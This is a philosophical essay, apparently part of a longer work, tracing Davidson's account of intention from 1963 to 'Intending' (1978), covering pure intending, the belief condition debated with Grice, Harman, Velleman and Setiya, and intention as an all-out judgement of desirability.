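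The repairs also rely on a notion that the 1963 theory did not have, that of an intention as something in the person that can precede a movement and guide it. Mele, Peacocke and Bishop all ask whether the movement carries out such an intention. Even Davidson's description of the climber as a man who "never chose to loosen his hold" suggests that a choice or an intention was missing.

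## 1974 to 1978: having an intention without having formed one

When Davidson described the climber who never chose to loosen his hold in 1973, his theory still contained no state of intending. "Freedom to Act" includes another case that seems to need one. A man decides on Monday to swallow a button on Tuesday, but doesn't do it. Davidson used this case only to show that someone who fails to do what he decided to do may still have been able to do it. He did not ask what was true of the man on Monday night, after he had decided but before he had acted. It is natural to say that the man intended to swallow the button, but Davidson's 1963 account explained talk of intentions as a way of redescribing actions, and there was not yet an action to redescribe.

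Davidson (1978) asks in *Intending* what such an intention is. He wants an answer that doesn't appeal to acts of will or simply add intending, unexplained, to the list of attitudes.

### The squirrel house

The essay begins with someone who intends to build a squirrel house but has not decided to build one, deliberated or reasoned about it, or formed an intention to do it. He may never build it, try to build it or do anything else to bring it about. Davidson calls this "pure intending", which may occur without prior practical reasoning or later action.

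Davidson does not explain how anyone gets into this condition, but it is easy to imagine an example. A man has watched squirrels from his kitchen window all winter. In March a neighbour asks about them, and he answers without a pause, "I'm going to build them a house." He has been meaning to do it for weeks, so he isn't making up his mind as he speaks. If the neighbour asks when he decided, he may truthfully reply that he never did. In April he breaks his wrist, in May he moves to a flat, and he never starts building the house.

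Nothing in the story suggests that the man made a decision and then forgot it. Someone who thinks that every intention begins with a decision could insist that he did, but the only reason to believe this is that the theory requires it. People do sometimes make up their minds by speaking, but if the man had decided while answering the neighbour, he would not have said that he had been meaning to do it for weeks.

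In the example, someone has an intention without the decision that usually precedes it or the action that usually follows. The 1963 account explained intentions by explaining actions, so it has trouble explaining an intention that is never acted on. Replacing it with the view that an intention is whatever a decision leaves behind also runs into trouble, because the person in the example never made a decision.

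Davidson adds that people often act intentionally without having formed an intention first. A diner in the middle of an argument about politics reaches for the salt. She does it on purpose, but she did not settle on doing it beforehand. Forming an intention, having it before one acts, and acting can therefore occur in several combinations:

| Formed the intention? | Had it beforehand? | Did the thing intentionally? | Example |
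|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A woman weighs the fence against the garden, decides on the fence and paints it that afternoon. |
| Yes | Yes | No | A man decides on Monday to swallow a button on Tuesday, and doesn't. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A man who has been meaning to build a squirrel house, without ever deciding to, builds one on a free Saturday. |
| No | Yes | No | The same man moves to a flat and never builds it. |
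| No | No | Yes | A diner reaches for the salt while arguing. |

Nobody forms an intention without having it, at least for a moment, so the table has no row for that.

### The tiger pit

A man digs a pit with the intention of trapping a tiger. On the 1963 account, his desire to trap a tiger and his belief that the pit will do it cause him to dig. In 1974 Davidson still found it plausible that nothing more is involved, and that the phrase "the intention of trapping a tiger" does not name anything further in the man or his digging. He called this reduction "not definitional but ontological". He had given up on defining acting with an intention, but he could still claim that it requires nothing to exist beyond the person's attitudes, beliefs and actions and the relations between them. He thought this was enough to explain how people can act on their own reasons in a world of causes.

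Suppose that the man intends to trap a tiger but is lying in a hammock. The phrase cannot describe what he is doing more fully, because he is doing nothing related to tigers. Something about him must still make it true that he has the intention, and Davidson concludes that it is probably a state, disposition or attitude of some sort. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Setiya makes the same point with someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet.

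The want and the belief that the man in the hammock has are not enough for an intention, so the earlier account can't be saved by appealing to them. *Prior intention* (2005), a chapter in the book *Action*, explains why. In the 1963 account, the reason had to cause the act. If there is no act, we have to drop that requirement, and having an intention becomes the same as having a reason. But people have reasons for many things that they don't intend to do. For example, if the man with the lifelong yen to drink a can of paint knows that there is paint in his garage, he has a primary reason for drinking it but no intention of doing so.

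It may also be true that the man in the hammock would dig a pit, with the intention of trapping a tiger, if he had a spade and a free afternoon. But explaining his intention this way makes it a disposition to act, and Davidson had said in 1963 that the phrase does not refer to a disposition either. Ferrero adds that a want and a belief might set off a chain of causes that ends in an act a week later, but on the early account nothing guides the person through that week.

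Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, sets out Davidson's argument. People never act on some of their intentions, so we can't analyse intending to do something in terms of the intention with which a person does it. That alone would have let Davidson keep his 1963 account for the digger and write a separate one for the man in the hammock. But he thought it "quite incredible" that a state of intending should exist and play no part when people act with an intention. If the man gets out of the hammock and starts to dig, the intention he had a moment ago presumably plays a part in his digging. Without an account of intending, Davidson's account of intentional action was therefore incomplete too.

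Hampshire replied to Davidson at the Jerusalem meeting, which ran from 28 to 31 December 1974, according to its published proceedings, *Philosophy of History and Action* (1978). Davidson remembered the reply as "spirited". Hampshire had a wider interest in the subject, and his *Comments* (1978) began by placing intention at the centre of the philosophy of history. He said that the concept marks the relation between thought, meaning and action, and that for historians and lawyers it is by far the most substantial concept of its kind. Historians and lawyers often need to know what people intended but never did. A historian may ask whether a general meant to cross the river before the snow came, and a lawyer whether a dying woman meant to change her will. A theory that explained intentions only through actions would not help them answer such questions.

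### Writing the word "action"

The squirrel house example shows that someone can have an intention without acting, but it does not show that someone who does act, like the digger, has the same kind of state as the man in the hammock plus an action. Speaks lists two comparisons that help to test the argument, the argument from illusion and counterfeit money. According to the argument from illusion, someone who hallucinates a dagger is aware of something other than a real dagger, so someone who sees a real dagger must also be directly aware of something other than the dagger. Many philosophers reject this step. Similarly, a counterfeit banknote may look exactly like a genuine one, but it does not follow that a genuine note is a counterfeit with something added.

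Davidson's example of writing the word "action" helps to fill this gap. Writing the letter "a" is itself an action, and he does it with the intention of starting something that he will finish only when he has written the rest. While he writes the "a", he has an attitude towards the whole act. A moment earlier, before his pen touched the paper, he may have had a pure intention to write the word, and he finds it hard to see how the two attitudes differ. He has begun to carry out his intention, but he asks why that should change his attitude. He concludes that something like pure intending must be present in any intentional action that takes much time or involves preparatory steps.

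If the telephone rings when he has written "act" and he never goes back to the page, his intention to write "action" is unfulfilled, like that of the man who moved to a flat, except that the writer had made a start. Any action that takes time could stop partway like this.

Later in the essay Davidson returns to the example and compares his reasons for intending to write the "c" with his reasons for writing it. While he is writing the "a", he intends to write the "c" next because he wants to write "action" and knows that the "c" comes after the "a". When he gets to the "c", he writes it for the same reasons, except that he now believes the moment for the "c" has come, whereas before he believed it was about to come. Davidson thinks Aristotle sometimes overlooked this difference, and so gave examples of practical reasoning in which a man wants to be warm, believes that a house will keep him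 warm, and immediately builds one. Practical reasoning may also end in an intention to act later.

Bayne (2002), in *Pure Intentions*, objects that the intention changes as the writing goes on. Drawing on the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, he distinguishes a resolve, which concerns only the future, from a volition, in which the person is already carrying out an idea. After writing the "a", the writer intends to write the "c" with the further intention of writing "tion", and after the "c" the writer has another new intention. Bayne thinks Davidson overlooked this because he treated the difference between a resolve and a volition as only a matter of delay.

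This is correct about the letters, but Bayne accepts that the writer's resolve to write the word stays the same, and that resolve is the attitude Davidson was talking about. Bayne's stronger point is that the writer's intention is now guiding his hand, and Davidson does not explain how. But the same state can affect what someone does at one time and not at another. A woman's belief that the ice is thin makes no difference to her movements until she reaches the pond, though she has the same belief all along.

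A follower of Anscombe could interpret the example differently. While Davidson is writing the "a", he is already writing the word "action", and would say so if someone asked what he was doing. So "with the intention of writing 'action'" gives a wider description of what he is doing now, as he held in 1963, and we don't need a state of intending too. Some later philosophers explained intentions for the future in the same way. The example does not refute this reading, and it supports Davidson's conclusion only if we already accept that the writer was in a state of intending before he began. Davidson argues for that with the squirrel house example.

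Davidson's new view also conflicts with his remark a year earlier, in "Freedom to Act", that a person may do something intentionally and yet never have "chosen, decided, tried, or intended to do it". By the end of 1974 he still held that people do things intentionally without having chosen or decided to, as the diner does when she reaches for the salt. But he could no longer say that they need not have intended to, at least when the action takes time. For brief actions his view is less clear. He allows that pure intending might involve something that is not always present in intentional action. Yet he also writes that once we recognize pure intending, we have no reason to deny that an intention of exactly the same kind is present when the person acts. Taken literally, this second remark implies that the diner intends to reach for the salt while she is reaching for it, though she had no such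 intention beforehand.

### What Davidson withdrew

In the 1980 introduction to his collected essays, Davidson admitted that intending had proved harder than he expected. He added that his work on it had "partially undermined" an important theme of the 1963 paper, the claim that phrases like "the intention with which James went to church" do not refer to anything. Ferrero regards this as a reversal, since Davidson came to accept intentions as psychological attitudes of a distinct and irreducible kind.

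"Partially" seems to be the right word. Davidson still held that reasons cause actions, and that the phrase "with the intention of" tells us more about an action by giving part of the reason for it. He also still rejected acts of will. But he gave up the claim that we need not suppose any state besides wanting and believing when a person acts with an intention. Ferrero counts the early theory's few assumptions among its merits, and this change made that merit smaller. Davidson did not revise the 1963 paper to hide the change, because critics had been discussing these papers for years and he thought it would be "mean spirited to try to move the target out of range".

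Davidson could now have given a much shorter theory of intentional action. In Speaks's formulation, a person does something intentionally if and only if her intention to do it causes her to do it. This would explain why the climber did not let go intentionally, since he never intended to. Speaks points out that Davidson never really considers this theory, and suggests that he was unwilling to leave intentions unanalysed. If we explain intentional action by intention, we still have to say what an intention is. Davidson therefore asks whether intending might be something already in his theory, and he begins with actions.

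### Is intending something people do?

One immediate objection is that intending is not an event, so it can't be something a person does. The man may intend to build a squirrel house all through March, even while asleep. Davidson responds by revising the proposal so that the action is forming an intention, and intending is the state of a person who has formed one and has not changed his mind.

This proposal depends entirely on the idea of forming an intention. But if forming an intention requires conscious deliberation or a decision, most intentions are not formed. Davidson's own example is the squirrel house. He therefore replaces forming an intention with the broader idea of *coming to have* one. This change may happen so slowly, or attract so little notice, that the person cannot say when it took place. It is still an event, and Davidson is willing to count it as an action, or at least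 as something the person does. Later in the essay, he uses "forming an intention" for one way of coming to have an intention, alongside deciding and choosing. Sometimes none of these descriptions applies.

Davidson sees no reason to reject this proposal, but he finds it uninformative. If we ask what state the man is in, we learn only that it is the state that results from coming to have an intention, which doesn't explain what having an intention is.

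Davidson considers explaining intention by how a person comes to have one, treating this, like other intentional actions, as an event that the person's desires and beliefs cause in the right way. He thinks this would lack the substance of his earlier account of action. When a man flips a switch, everyone can see what he did, and we can then ask which of his reasons caused it. But when the man came to intend to build a squirrel house, nobody, including him, observed the event. We know that it happened only because he now has the intention, so we cannot use the event to explain what the intention is.

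Davidson allows that we could call coming to have an intention an action, which seems too generous. In "Agency" he had required a person to know, under some description, what she is doing, and a change that she doesn't notice fails this test. In 1973 he had also argued that coming to have a desire or a belief is not something an agent does. He gives no reason for treating intentions differently, and a man who slowly comes to intend to build a squirrel house seems no more active than one who slowly comes to want to. A decision is a much better candidate for an action, though whether decisions are mental acts became a separate dispute. But even if all decisions are actions, this shows only that the intentions that begin with a decision begin with an action.

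### Saying, promising and commanding oneself

Davidson next considers an observable act, saying "I intend to do it" or "I will do it", which resembles forming an intention. In the right circumstances, saying this can commit a person to acting, and if she then doesn't act, other people may reasonably ask why. Someone who says "I promise" in such circumstances thereby promises. Perhaps someone who says "I intend to" likewise forms an intention by saying it, and having the intention is simply the position she is in afterward.

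This theory would have made the expression of intention, Anscombe's first heading, central to the subject again. Because the theory has to allow for people who form intentions without speaking, Davidson mentions the idea of "saying in one's heart", citing Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*. On a variant of the theory, forming an intention is giving oneself a command, or is at least like doing so. This resembles Hare's account of moral judgement.

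One of Davidson's reasons for rejecting both versions is that promises and commands depend on very specific conventions. A few words can put someone under an obligation because there is an established practice of giving and accepting promises. No such conventions govern the forming of intentions.

Intentions and promises also differ when people change their minds. If a woman promises to drive her brother to the airport and then doesn't because she has changed her mind, she owes him an explanation or an apology. If she only intended to drive to the coast by herself and changed her mind, she does not normally owe anyone an apology, including herself. Davidson does not rule out obligations to oneself, but he claims that intending does not normally create one.

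The command theory does better on this point. Davidson observes that a person can disobey a command only while it is in force, and that when someone changes his mind, his original intention is no longer in force. He presents this as a difference between commands and intentions, but a supporter of the theory could use it in the theory's defence. The person who gives a command can usually withdraw it, so if I command myself to drive to the coast and then change my mind, I could simply be cancelling the command. That would explain why I have not disobeyed it.

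Davidson's last argument is that promising and commanding, "as we usually understand them", are necessarily public, and forming an intention is not. This argument has little force against anyone who already believes that people can say things in their hearts, since that idea is meant to allow for a private version of speech.

A better argument against the command theory is that a person can give himself an order without intending to carry it out. A man lying in bed on a cold morning may tell himself "Get up!" several times while having no intention of moving. The theory could require him to accept the command as well as issue it. But accepting a command to get up seems to involve coming to intend to get up, so the theory would be using the notion it was supposed to explain. The squirrel house case is also a problem for the theory, because the man came to have his intention without saying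 anything to himself. To include him, the theory would have to count an unnoticed change as silent speech, and it would then no longer rely on a familiar, observable event, which was what made it attractive. Davidson grants that forming an intention may be an action, but he denies that it is a performance or that having an intention generally results from one.

Davidson also grants that the theory is right about some of what people say. In the right setting, telling someone "I'll be there" is much like promising, and occasionally it is a promise. The speaker gives the hearer reason to think that she believes she will come. Even if she does not believe it, and does not want him to think she does, he has grounds for complaint if she stays at home. If she is sincere, she both intends to come and believes that she will. Davidson thinks that reasoning of this kind has led many philosophers to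 hold that nobody intends to do something without believing that they will do it, and a few to conclude that the intention is itself a sort of belief. He objects that the commitment may come from saying it aloud, whereas the man with the squirrel house might have had his intention for weeks before he told anyone.

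## 1978: intention as a judgement that an action is desirable

A bad argument for tying intention to belief could still have a true conclusion, so Davidson looks for cases in which someone intends to do something without believing that they will do it.

### Doubting one's own success

A man writes his will with the intention of providing for his children. He may doubt until he dies that he has succeeded, because courts may set the will aside and the money may lose its value. Davidson argues that if the will does provide for them, the man was intentionally providing for them as he wrote it. For those who deny that a man can now be providing for a welfare that depends on later events, Davidson returns to the writer from "Agency", who is intentionally making ten carbon copies without knowing that he is succeeding.

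Both men are already acting, so neither example is a case of pure intending, but Davidson finds it hard to imagine that the point does not carry over to such cases. The man with the will also intends to secure his children's welfare. If he can doubt that he is now doing what he intends, he can surely doubt that he will do it.

One could reply that these men only intend to *try*. Davidson thinks this misdescribes them, since we would say that the writer is trying to make ten copies and intends to make them. He allows that people speak of intending to try when the action is wholly in the future and they are doubtful enough about it, as a novice might say that she intends to try to swim the Channel. But he denies that everyone with some doubt about the outcome has only an intention to try.

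### Grice's concert-goer

At Chapel Hill, the British philosopher Paul Grice gave an early version of "Intending" what Davidson called "a thorough going over". Grice held that people intend, in the strict sense, only what they are sure they will do. He argued for this in "Intention and Uncertainty", a lecture in the British Academy's *Proceedings* (1971). In his example, a man says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When a friend tells him that he will enjoy it, the man answers that he may not be there, because the police are going to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The baffled friend says that the man should have mentioned this at the start. He could have said that he hoped to go, or that he intended to go if he could or if he was not in prison.

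If Grice is right, the man's first remark was at best short for something more accurate, and Davidson considers three candidates. "I hope to go" does not state an intention. "I intend to go if I can" adds nothing if people cannot intend what they think is impossible. "I intend to go if I am not in prison" sounds best, and on Grice's view it is more accurate because it implies a weaker belief, that the man will be at the concert if he is free.

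By that standard, however, the longer statement is still not accurate enough, because the man doesn't believe that he will go if he changes his mind or if something other than prison prevents him. Adding these conditions would give something like "I intend to go if nothing prevents me and I don't change my mind", from which a hearer learns almost nothing about what the man expects. He also couldn't list the conditions one by one, because nobody can foresee everything that might stop him. Davidson concludes that the man's first remark was accurate but misleading, and that he could have corrected this by adding that he might be in jail. Someone who says "I intend to be there, but I may not be" is not contradicting himself, though he may puzzle people until he explains.

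Some intentions are genuinely conditional. A woman may intend to leave a party early if the music is too loud. Davidson thinks a genuine condition like this is connected with a reason the person already has. The woman intends to leave if the music is too loud because she already dislikes loud music. Being unable to leave would not be a reason for or against leaving, so "if I can" is a bogus condition. Ferrero says that genuine conditions affect whether the action is advisable, while bogus ones affect only whether it is possible.

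The condition "if I don't change my mind" is harder to classify. Davidson says that people do not usually treat a possible change of mind as a reason to modify what they intend now, unless they expect the change to come from something they already regard as a reason. A buyer may know that he would lose interest in a house if a survey found damp. He can intend to buy it provided that it is dry, since damp already counts against it for him. He does not need to add "provided that I still want it".

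So the conditions that belong in a statement of intention differ from those a person would have to add to believe it fully as a prediction. This is strong evidence against treating statements of intention as predictions. It is weaker evidence against Grice, who could say that "intend" has a loose everyday use and a strict one, and that the concert-goer was speaking loosely. But Grice would then need a reason independent of his theory to think that the strict use captures what intending is.

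### The sailor's reasons

Davidson's strongest argument is about reasons. A sailor intends to reef the mainsail (reduce the area of sail exposed to the wind) because a squall is coming, capsizing would be a shame, and reefing will prevent it. These are good reasons for reefing, but by themselves they are no evidence that she *will* reef, since many sailors have had the same reasons and not reefed.

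With further premises, she could use these reasons to predict that she will reef. The approaching squall is some evidence that she believes a squall is coming, and the shame of capsizing is some evidence that she wants to avoid capsizing. If she has that belief and that want, she probably intends to reef, and so probably will. But she would then be reasoning about herself as an onlooker might. The reasons for the intention and for the prediction may overlap, but the smallest natural set of reasons that supports the intention does not support the prediction.

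Some philosophers had described an intention as a special kind of belief about one's own future that a person does not reach by reasoning from evidence. Davidson answers that how someone came to hold a belief does not affect what counts as a reason for it. If a man believes it will rain because his grandmother said so in a dream, a falling barometer is still a reason to believe it and the dream is not. Likewise, even if the sailor's supposed belief that she will reef comes directly from her thoughts about the squall, the squall is not evidence that she will.

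### What defenders of a belief condition can say

The sailor example is an argument against identifying an intention with a belief, and several people who think that intending requires belief can accept it, including Grice. According to Setiya, Grice thought that if deciding to do something included coming to believe without evidence that one will do it, deciding would be "licensed wishful thinking". Grice held instead that a person wills to do something, which involves no belief, and then infers from her will and her knowledge of her abilities that she will do it. This is close to the reasoning of Davidson's onlooker. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, argues that intending to do something entails believing that one will, but that the belief is no part of the intention.

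Gilbert Harman and David Velleman go further and count intentions as beliefs. In Harman's later work, an intention is a belief about what one is doing or will do that can guide action through practical thought. For Velleman, it is an expectation that makes itself come true, which the person has because she wants it to come true. Both respond to the sailor's case by denying that she needs the evidence before she forms the belief. If she knows that she usually does what she settles on, then once she has settled on reefing she has enough evidence that she will reef. So she may form the belief, knowing that it will be well supported as soon as she has it.

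This answer permits too much. Someone at the edge of a chasm may know that believing he can leap it would give him the strength. The belief would be well supported once he had it, but it is doubtful that this justifies adopting it. Setiya thinks that deciding to reef a sail is not like this leap of faith. Bratman found a different problem in Velleman's theory. If people generally tend to make their expectations come true, a woman who expects to trip on the next step should be as strongly moved to trip as she is to do what she intends.

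Setiya thinks that intending involves belief, but he does not treat the sailor's thoughts about the squall as evidence for a prediction. He suggests that beliefs normally need prior evidence and that intentions are sometimes exempt, perhaps when the person knows how to do the action. Davidson's argument has less force against this view because it depends on the assumption that only reasons for thinking a belief true can entitle a person to it. That assumption is natural, and anyone who gives it up for intentions needs to explain why intentions are special.

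The carbon copier example raises a more general difficulty because it casts doubt on even the modest claim that intending requires believing. Defenders have responded to it in three ways.

Harman and Velleman say that the writer intends only to try to make ten legible copies. David Pears, in a 1985 paper, asked whether a person who tries and fails has done what he intended. Suppose the writer presses as hard as he can and gets nine legible copies. If he intended only to try for ten, he has fully carried out his intention, but he won't think so when he sees that the tenth copy is illegible. The proposal also doesn't help with Bratman's example of a man who intends to post some bills on the way to work but doesn't believe he will, because he knows how forgetful he is. He can't say instead that he believes he will try, because if he forgets the bills he won't try either.

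Michael Thompson argues that the writer does have the belief. A man can be crossing a road even if a car is about to hit him, so someone can be doing something without going on to finish it. Similarly, the writer knows that he *is making* ten copies, though he is unsure whether they will all go through on the first attempt. This is plausible if he means to check the bottom sheet and press again if necessary. It is much less clear that he knows this if he has only one chance. The forgetful man is also a problem for Thompson's reply, since he has not yet started his journey.

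Pears and Setiya weaken the belief condition. On Setiya's proposal, someone who forms an intention becomes more confident that she will do the thing than she would otherwise have been. His example is a man recovering from paralysis who tries to clench his fist behind his back, under anaesthetic, and has no idea whether he is succeeding. He is surely more confident that he is clenching it than he would be if he were not trying. The same is true of the writer and even of the forgetful man. This seems the most defensible version of the belief condition, and none of Davidson's examples refutes it. It is also much weaker than the thesis Davidson attacked, since a person can satisfy it while thinking that she will probably fail.

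Davidson himself held that anyone who acts intentionally must have some belief about the action. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, separates two claims. The stronger, which the example of the writer refutes, is that a person who acts must know of her action under every description under which it is intentional. The weaker, which Davidson kept, is that she must know of it under at least one such description. A person tying her shoelaces, he said, knows that she is moving her body in just the way required to tie them. The writer knows at least that he is pressing hard with his pen.

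Hunter also distinguishes two beliefs in Davidson's theory. A man who turns on a light believes that flipping this switch would light the room, which he could believe without ever touching it. This general belief helps cause his action. As he flips the switch, he also believes of that particular movement that it is a flipping of the switch, and his awareness of acting consists in this belief. Hunter thinks Davidson conflated the two beliefs in 1963 but had separated them by the time he wrote "Intending". He also notes that Anscombe, whom readers usually contrast with Davidson, thought that people often fail in their larger aims but are wrong only in exceptional cases about the more immediate descriptions of what they are doing. If Hunter is right, both philosophers held that someone who acts intentionally knows what he is doing under some description. But this applies only to people who are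 acting, so it requires nothing of someone lying in a hammock.

### Wanting to go to London

Davidson next considers whether intending is a kind of wanting. This view has an advantage over the view that intending is a kind of belief, because reasons for intending to do something are very much like reasons for doing it. The sailor's reasons for intending to reef are also what make reefing attractive to her.

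In a broad sense of "want", people want to do whatever they intend to do. Setiya reports that philosophers of intention generally agree on this. Someone who intends to visit a tedious uncle out of duty may deny that she wants to go, but she lacks only an appetite for it. People don't intend to do everything they want to do, however. Davidson says that he wants to go to London next week and thinks he could, but doesn't intend to, because going would interfere with other things he wants more.

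Davidson argues that wants and intentions express different sorts of evaluation. He does not treat an intention as the strongest want, though that would be the obvious explanation.

### The sweet that may be poisoned

Suppose a man wants something sweet, sees a toffee and eats it. In the 1963 account, his want and his belief that the toffee is sweet are the premises of an argument. Davidson had proposed that an evaluative sentence, such as "My eating something sweet is desirable", expresses the want. But what does that sentence mean?

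If the premise has the form of a law, it means that any action of the agent's that is an eating of something sweet is desirable. Someone who accepted this law would have to eat every sweet thing he could get. Bayne recounts that Anscombe had earlier called a similar premise, "Do everything conducive to not having a car crash", insane, because there are usually a hundred incompatible things that would be conducive to not having one.

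Davidson adds that such laws can contradict each other. Most people who like sweets also think it undesirable to eat poison, and a toffee may be both sweet and poisonous. The man could then reason:

1. Any eating of something sweet is desirable.
2. Any eating of something poisonous is undesirable.
3. Eating this toffee would be an eating of something sweet and of something poisonous.
4. So eating this toffee is desirable, and it is undesirable.

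If undesirable actions are not desirable, this is a contradiction like the one about the lie that would save a life. Davidson removes it in the same way, by treating the first two premises as prima facie judgements. Eating the toffee is desirable *in so far as* it is sweet, and undesirable *in so far as* it is poisonous. The man cannot validly drop these qualifications and conclude that eating the toffee simply is desirable.

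But he does eat it, and Davidson thinks that this goes beyond the prima facie judgement. The toffee's sweetness is a reason for eating it. By eating it, he shows that he took its sweetness to be enough of a reason, not outweighed by other considerations. The judgement that corresponds to his action is therefore unconditional, such as "This action is desirable". Davidson now also calls it an all-out judgement.

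The 1963 account therefore left something out. From the cook's desire for a tastier stew and her belief about sage, we can work out the intention with which she added the sage, but not how she concluded that adding it was worth doing. She may have weighed other things, such as a guest's dislike of sage, that do not appear in her primary reason. Davidson also explains why he had overlooked the extra judgement. When an action is brief, we seem free to follow Aristotle and identify the judgement with the action itself, so that eating the toffee just *is* concluding that eating it is desirable, and there is no separate judgement to notice. Davidson says that his view does not depend on this identification.

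Identifying the judgement with the action makes it harder to say what causes what. On Ferrero's reading of the new view, an all-out judgement causes the action. That cannot be true where the two are identical, since nothing causes itself. Hunter suggests that Davidson may have thought that a person's awareness of what she is doing is also identical with the action, though Davidson never affirmed this. Her reasons would then cause the action and the awareness together.

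Bayne objects that Davidson has not shown that people cannot act on a prima facie judgement. People may be unreasonable to do something merely because it has one attractive feature, but they sometimes do it. A defender can reply that a person who grabs every sweet in reach is treating sweetness as enough, and that this is all Davidson means by an all-out judgement. Davidson adds in a footnote that nothing should depend on the word "judgement". Somebody who wants a sweet need not have thought that it would be good to eat one, and Davidson is only describing the form of sentence that would express each attitude.

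The problem with this reply is that if acting on a consideration is all it takes to judge it sufficient, then everyone who acts on purpose has made an all-out judgement, and no counterexample is possible. It also becomes less clear why we should call the attitude evaluative, and McDowell thinks we should not. On his view, a person expresses an intention in action by saying what she is doing, as in "I am crossing the road", and Davidson's verdict that crossing the road is desirable adds something that her intention does not contain.

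### Judging an action that has not happened

A man who judges outright that *this* eating is desirable is judging an actual action, but a man who intends to eat something sweet after lunch has no such action to judge yet. Davidson thought in 1978 that he could judge only a kind of action. This seems to bring back the original problem, because some possible acts of eating something sweet would kill him, and it would be "mad" to judge that every one of them is desirable.

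Davidson's solution is that the man judges against a background of beliefs. He does not think that the toffees are poisoned or belong to someone else, or that he is about to have a dental operation. He can therefore sensibly judge that any act of eating something sweet, of the sort he expects to be open to him after lunch, would be desirable. Eating a poisoned toffee is not an exception to his judgement, because his judgement never covered it.

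"Any" here must mean "any one", not "all". If there are fifty harmless toffees in the bowl, the man does not intend to eat fifty. He judges that eating any one of them would do. If he judged that it would be good to eat them all, he would be accepting a smaller version of Anscombe's insane premise.

Davidson had distinguished a judgement made in the light of everything a person considers, which is still prima facie, from an unconditional one. He now says that an intention is unconditional but made in the light of what the person believes. His answer to the apparent contradiction is that beliefs support one option over another in a prima facie judgement, whereas in an intention they settle which options there are to judge. *Davidson on Pure Intending* (Hossein Khani 2021) quotes his later statement that consistency with a person's beliefs reduces the alternatives but "does not help select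 one".

The later statement comes from 1985, when Davidson replied to his critics in a volume of essays on his work. London Review of Books' *Weak Wills* counts five papers in the volume on his treatment of intention. In one reply, he withdrew part of the 1978 argument. He had supposed that people can pick out particular past and present actions but not future ones. "This now seems to me simply wrong," he wrote. Future actions have unique descriptions, as other things do, and people can even pick them out by reference to themselves and the present moment. For example, a woman may judge that drinking tomorrow's first cup of coffee will be desirable.

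Davidson's 1978 reason for saying that intentions concern only kinds of action was therefore bad, but some intentions must still be general. A description of a future action refers to something only if the action is going to happen. The man who moved to a flat never built a squirrel house, so "the squirrel house building that I shall do this spring" referred to nothing. Yet his intention was the same as it would have been if he had built one. Hunter similarly argues that someone still considering whether to do something has no particular act to think about, only a kind of act. Davidson's correction is a good answer to the claim that nobody can refer to a future action, but it does not show that people who intend something always refer to one.

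### The squirrel house again

Davidson's answer to the question that opens the essay is that to intend to do something, without yet doing it, is to hold an all-out judgement that such an action is desirable. People may reach this judgement by deciding or choosing, but they need not.

Davidson speaks of coming to have "such a judgement or attitude", so he seems to mean something that a person can hold for months. This fits the man with the squirrels. People often come to hold a view without drawing a conclusion. Someone may realize in June that she has thought for months that a colleague is unhappy, and be unable to say when she began to think so. In the same way, the man may have come to regard building a squirrel house as the thing to do at some point during the winter, without making what he would call a decision. If "judgement" meant an episode of making up one's mind, the theory would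 wrongly imply that he had no intention, because he never had such an episode.

### Breakfast, and what one thinks impossible

In Davidson's example, he intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow. He knows that he won't eat one unless he is hungry, and he thinks, but isn't certain, that he will be. He argues that "I intend to eat a hearty breakfast" states his intention more accurately than the seemingly more careful "I intend to eat a hearty breakfast if I'm hungry." He has the conditional intention only because the unconditional one implies it, and someone who knew only the conditional one would not know that he expects to be hungry.

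He assumes that he will be hungry and would not have the intention otherwise, but this assumption is not part of what he intends. Davidson says that the existence of an intention "is conditioned by my beliefs", though the intention is not conditional in form. He compares an intention to an interim report on what kind of action is desirable, given what the person now knows and believes. If the person's view of the situation turns out to be wrong, he has in general no reason to act as he intended. Davidson infers that an intention need not be anything like a resolve or a commitment, though saying that one has an intention may sometimes amount to that.

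This also explains why it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but perhaps I won't", the remark that made the belief condition attractive. The speaker's intention rests on a view of the future, and she then casts doubt on that view. She cannot remove the oddity by listing everything that might go wrong, because her view of the future was never part of what she intended. Davidson can therefore explain the connection between intention and belief without making the belief part of the intention.

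The one limit Davidson sets is that a person cannot intend to do what she believes she cannot do. No action of that sort is consistent with her beliefs, so there is nothing for her to judge desirable. For this limit to hold, the judgement must include the thought that at least one such action is open to her. Davidson seems to have understood it this way, since he says there can be no such judgement when no action fits the person's beliefs. Without that thought, "Any action of that sort that fits my beliefs is desirable" would be trivially true if no action fitted them, just as "All the unicorns in this field are white" is trivially true in logic.

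The limit is much weaker than Grice's. The carbon copier doubts that he will make ten copies but doesn't think it impossible, so he can intend to. If the concert-goer were already in a cell with no hope of release, he could wish to hear the concert but could no longer intend to. Davidson is less definite about the cases in between. He says that being reasonably sure something will prevent an action "perhaps" defeats the intention, but simple uncertainty need not.

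### Intentions and wishes

If an intention is a judgement that something would be desirable, it may seem hard to distinguish from a wish. Davidson first sets aside wishes for things a person believes she cannot have, since nobody can intend those. He then sets aside wishes that rest on only some of a person's reasons. When someone says "I wish I could go to London next week", going may be consistent with everything she believes, but it is not consistent with everything she wants, so her wish expresses a prima facie judgement.

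Davidson holds that a judgement that an action is desirable in the light of all one's reasons is an intention, not merely a wish, when one thinks that one can do it and sees one's way clear to doing it. He allows for borderline cases.

Many people would say that intending to act takes more than judging the action desirable. A woman may think that phoning her estranged brother this evening would be desirable all told, know that nothing prevents her, and still not have decided to do it. On Davidson's view, either she has not judged it desirable outright or she already intends to phone. He can reply that her hesitation shows that some consideration still weighs with her, and sometimes this will be true. But if it is true by definition whenever someone hesitates, it gives us no independent test of whether she has made the judgement.

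Ferrero describes a related gap at the moment of action. Suppose the woman does intend to phone at eight. Eight o'clock comes and she knows it, but she stays in her chair. Davidson had placed weakness of will between what a person judges best all things considered and what she judges best outright. The woman has already made the outright judgement, and her failure comes afterwards. Davidson could say that she dropped the judgement at the last moment, but she may insist that she still thought she should phone and still meant to.

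### What the theory leaves unreduced

Davidson claims partial success for his account, which places intention among attitudes that everyone already accepts. Intending and wanting are both pro attitudes, which value judgements express. Wants, principles, prejudices and felt duties provide reasons, and prima facie judgements express these attitudes. Intentions are all-out, and pure intentions are the all-out judgements a person makes about her own future actions in the light of her beliefs.

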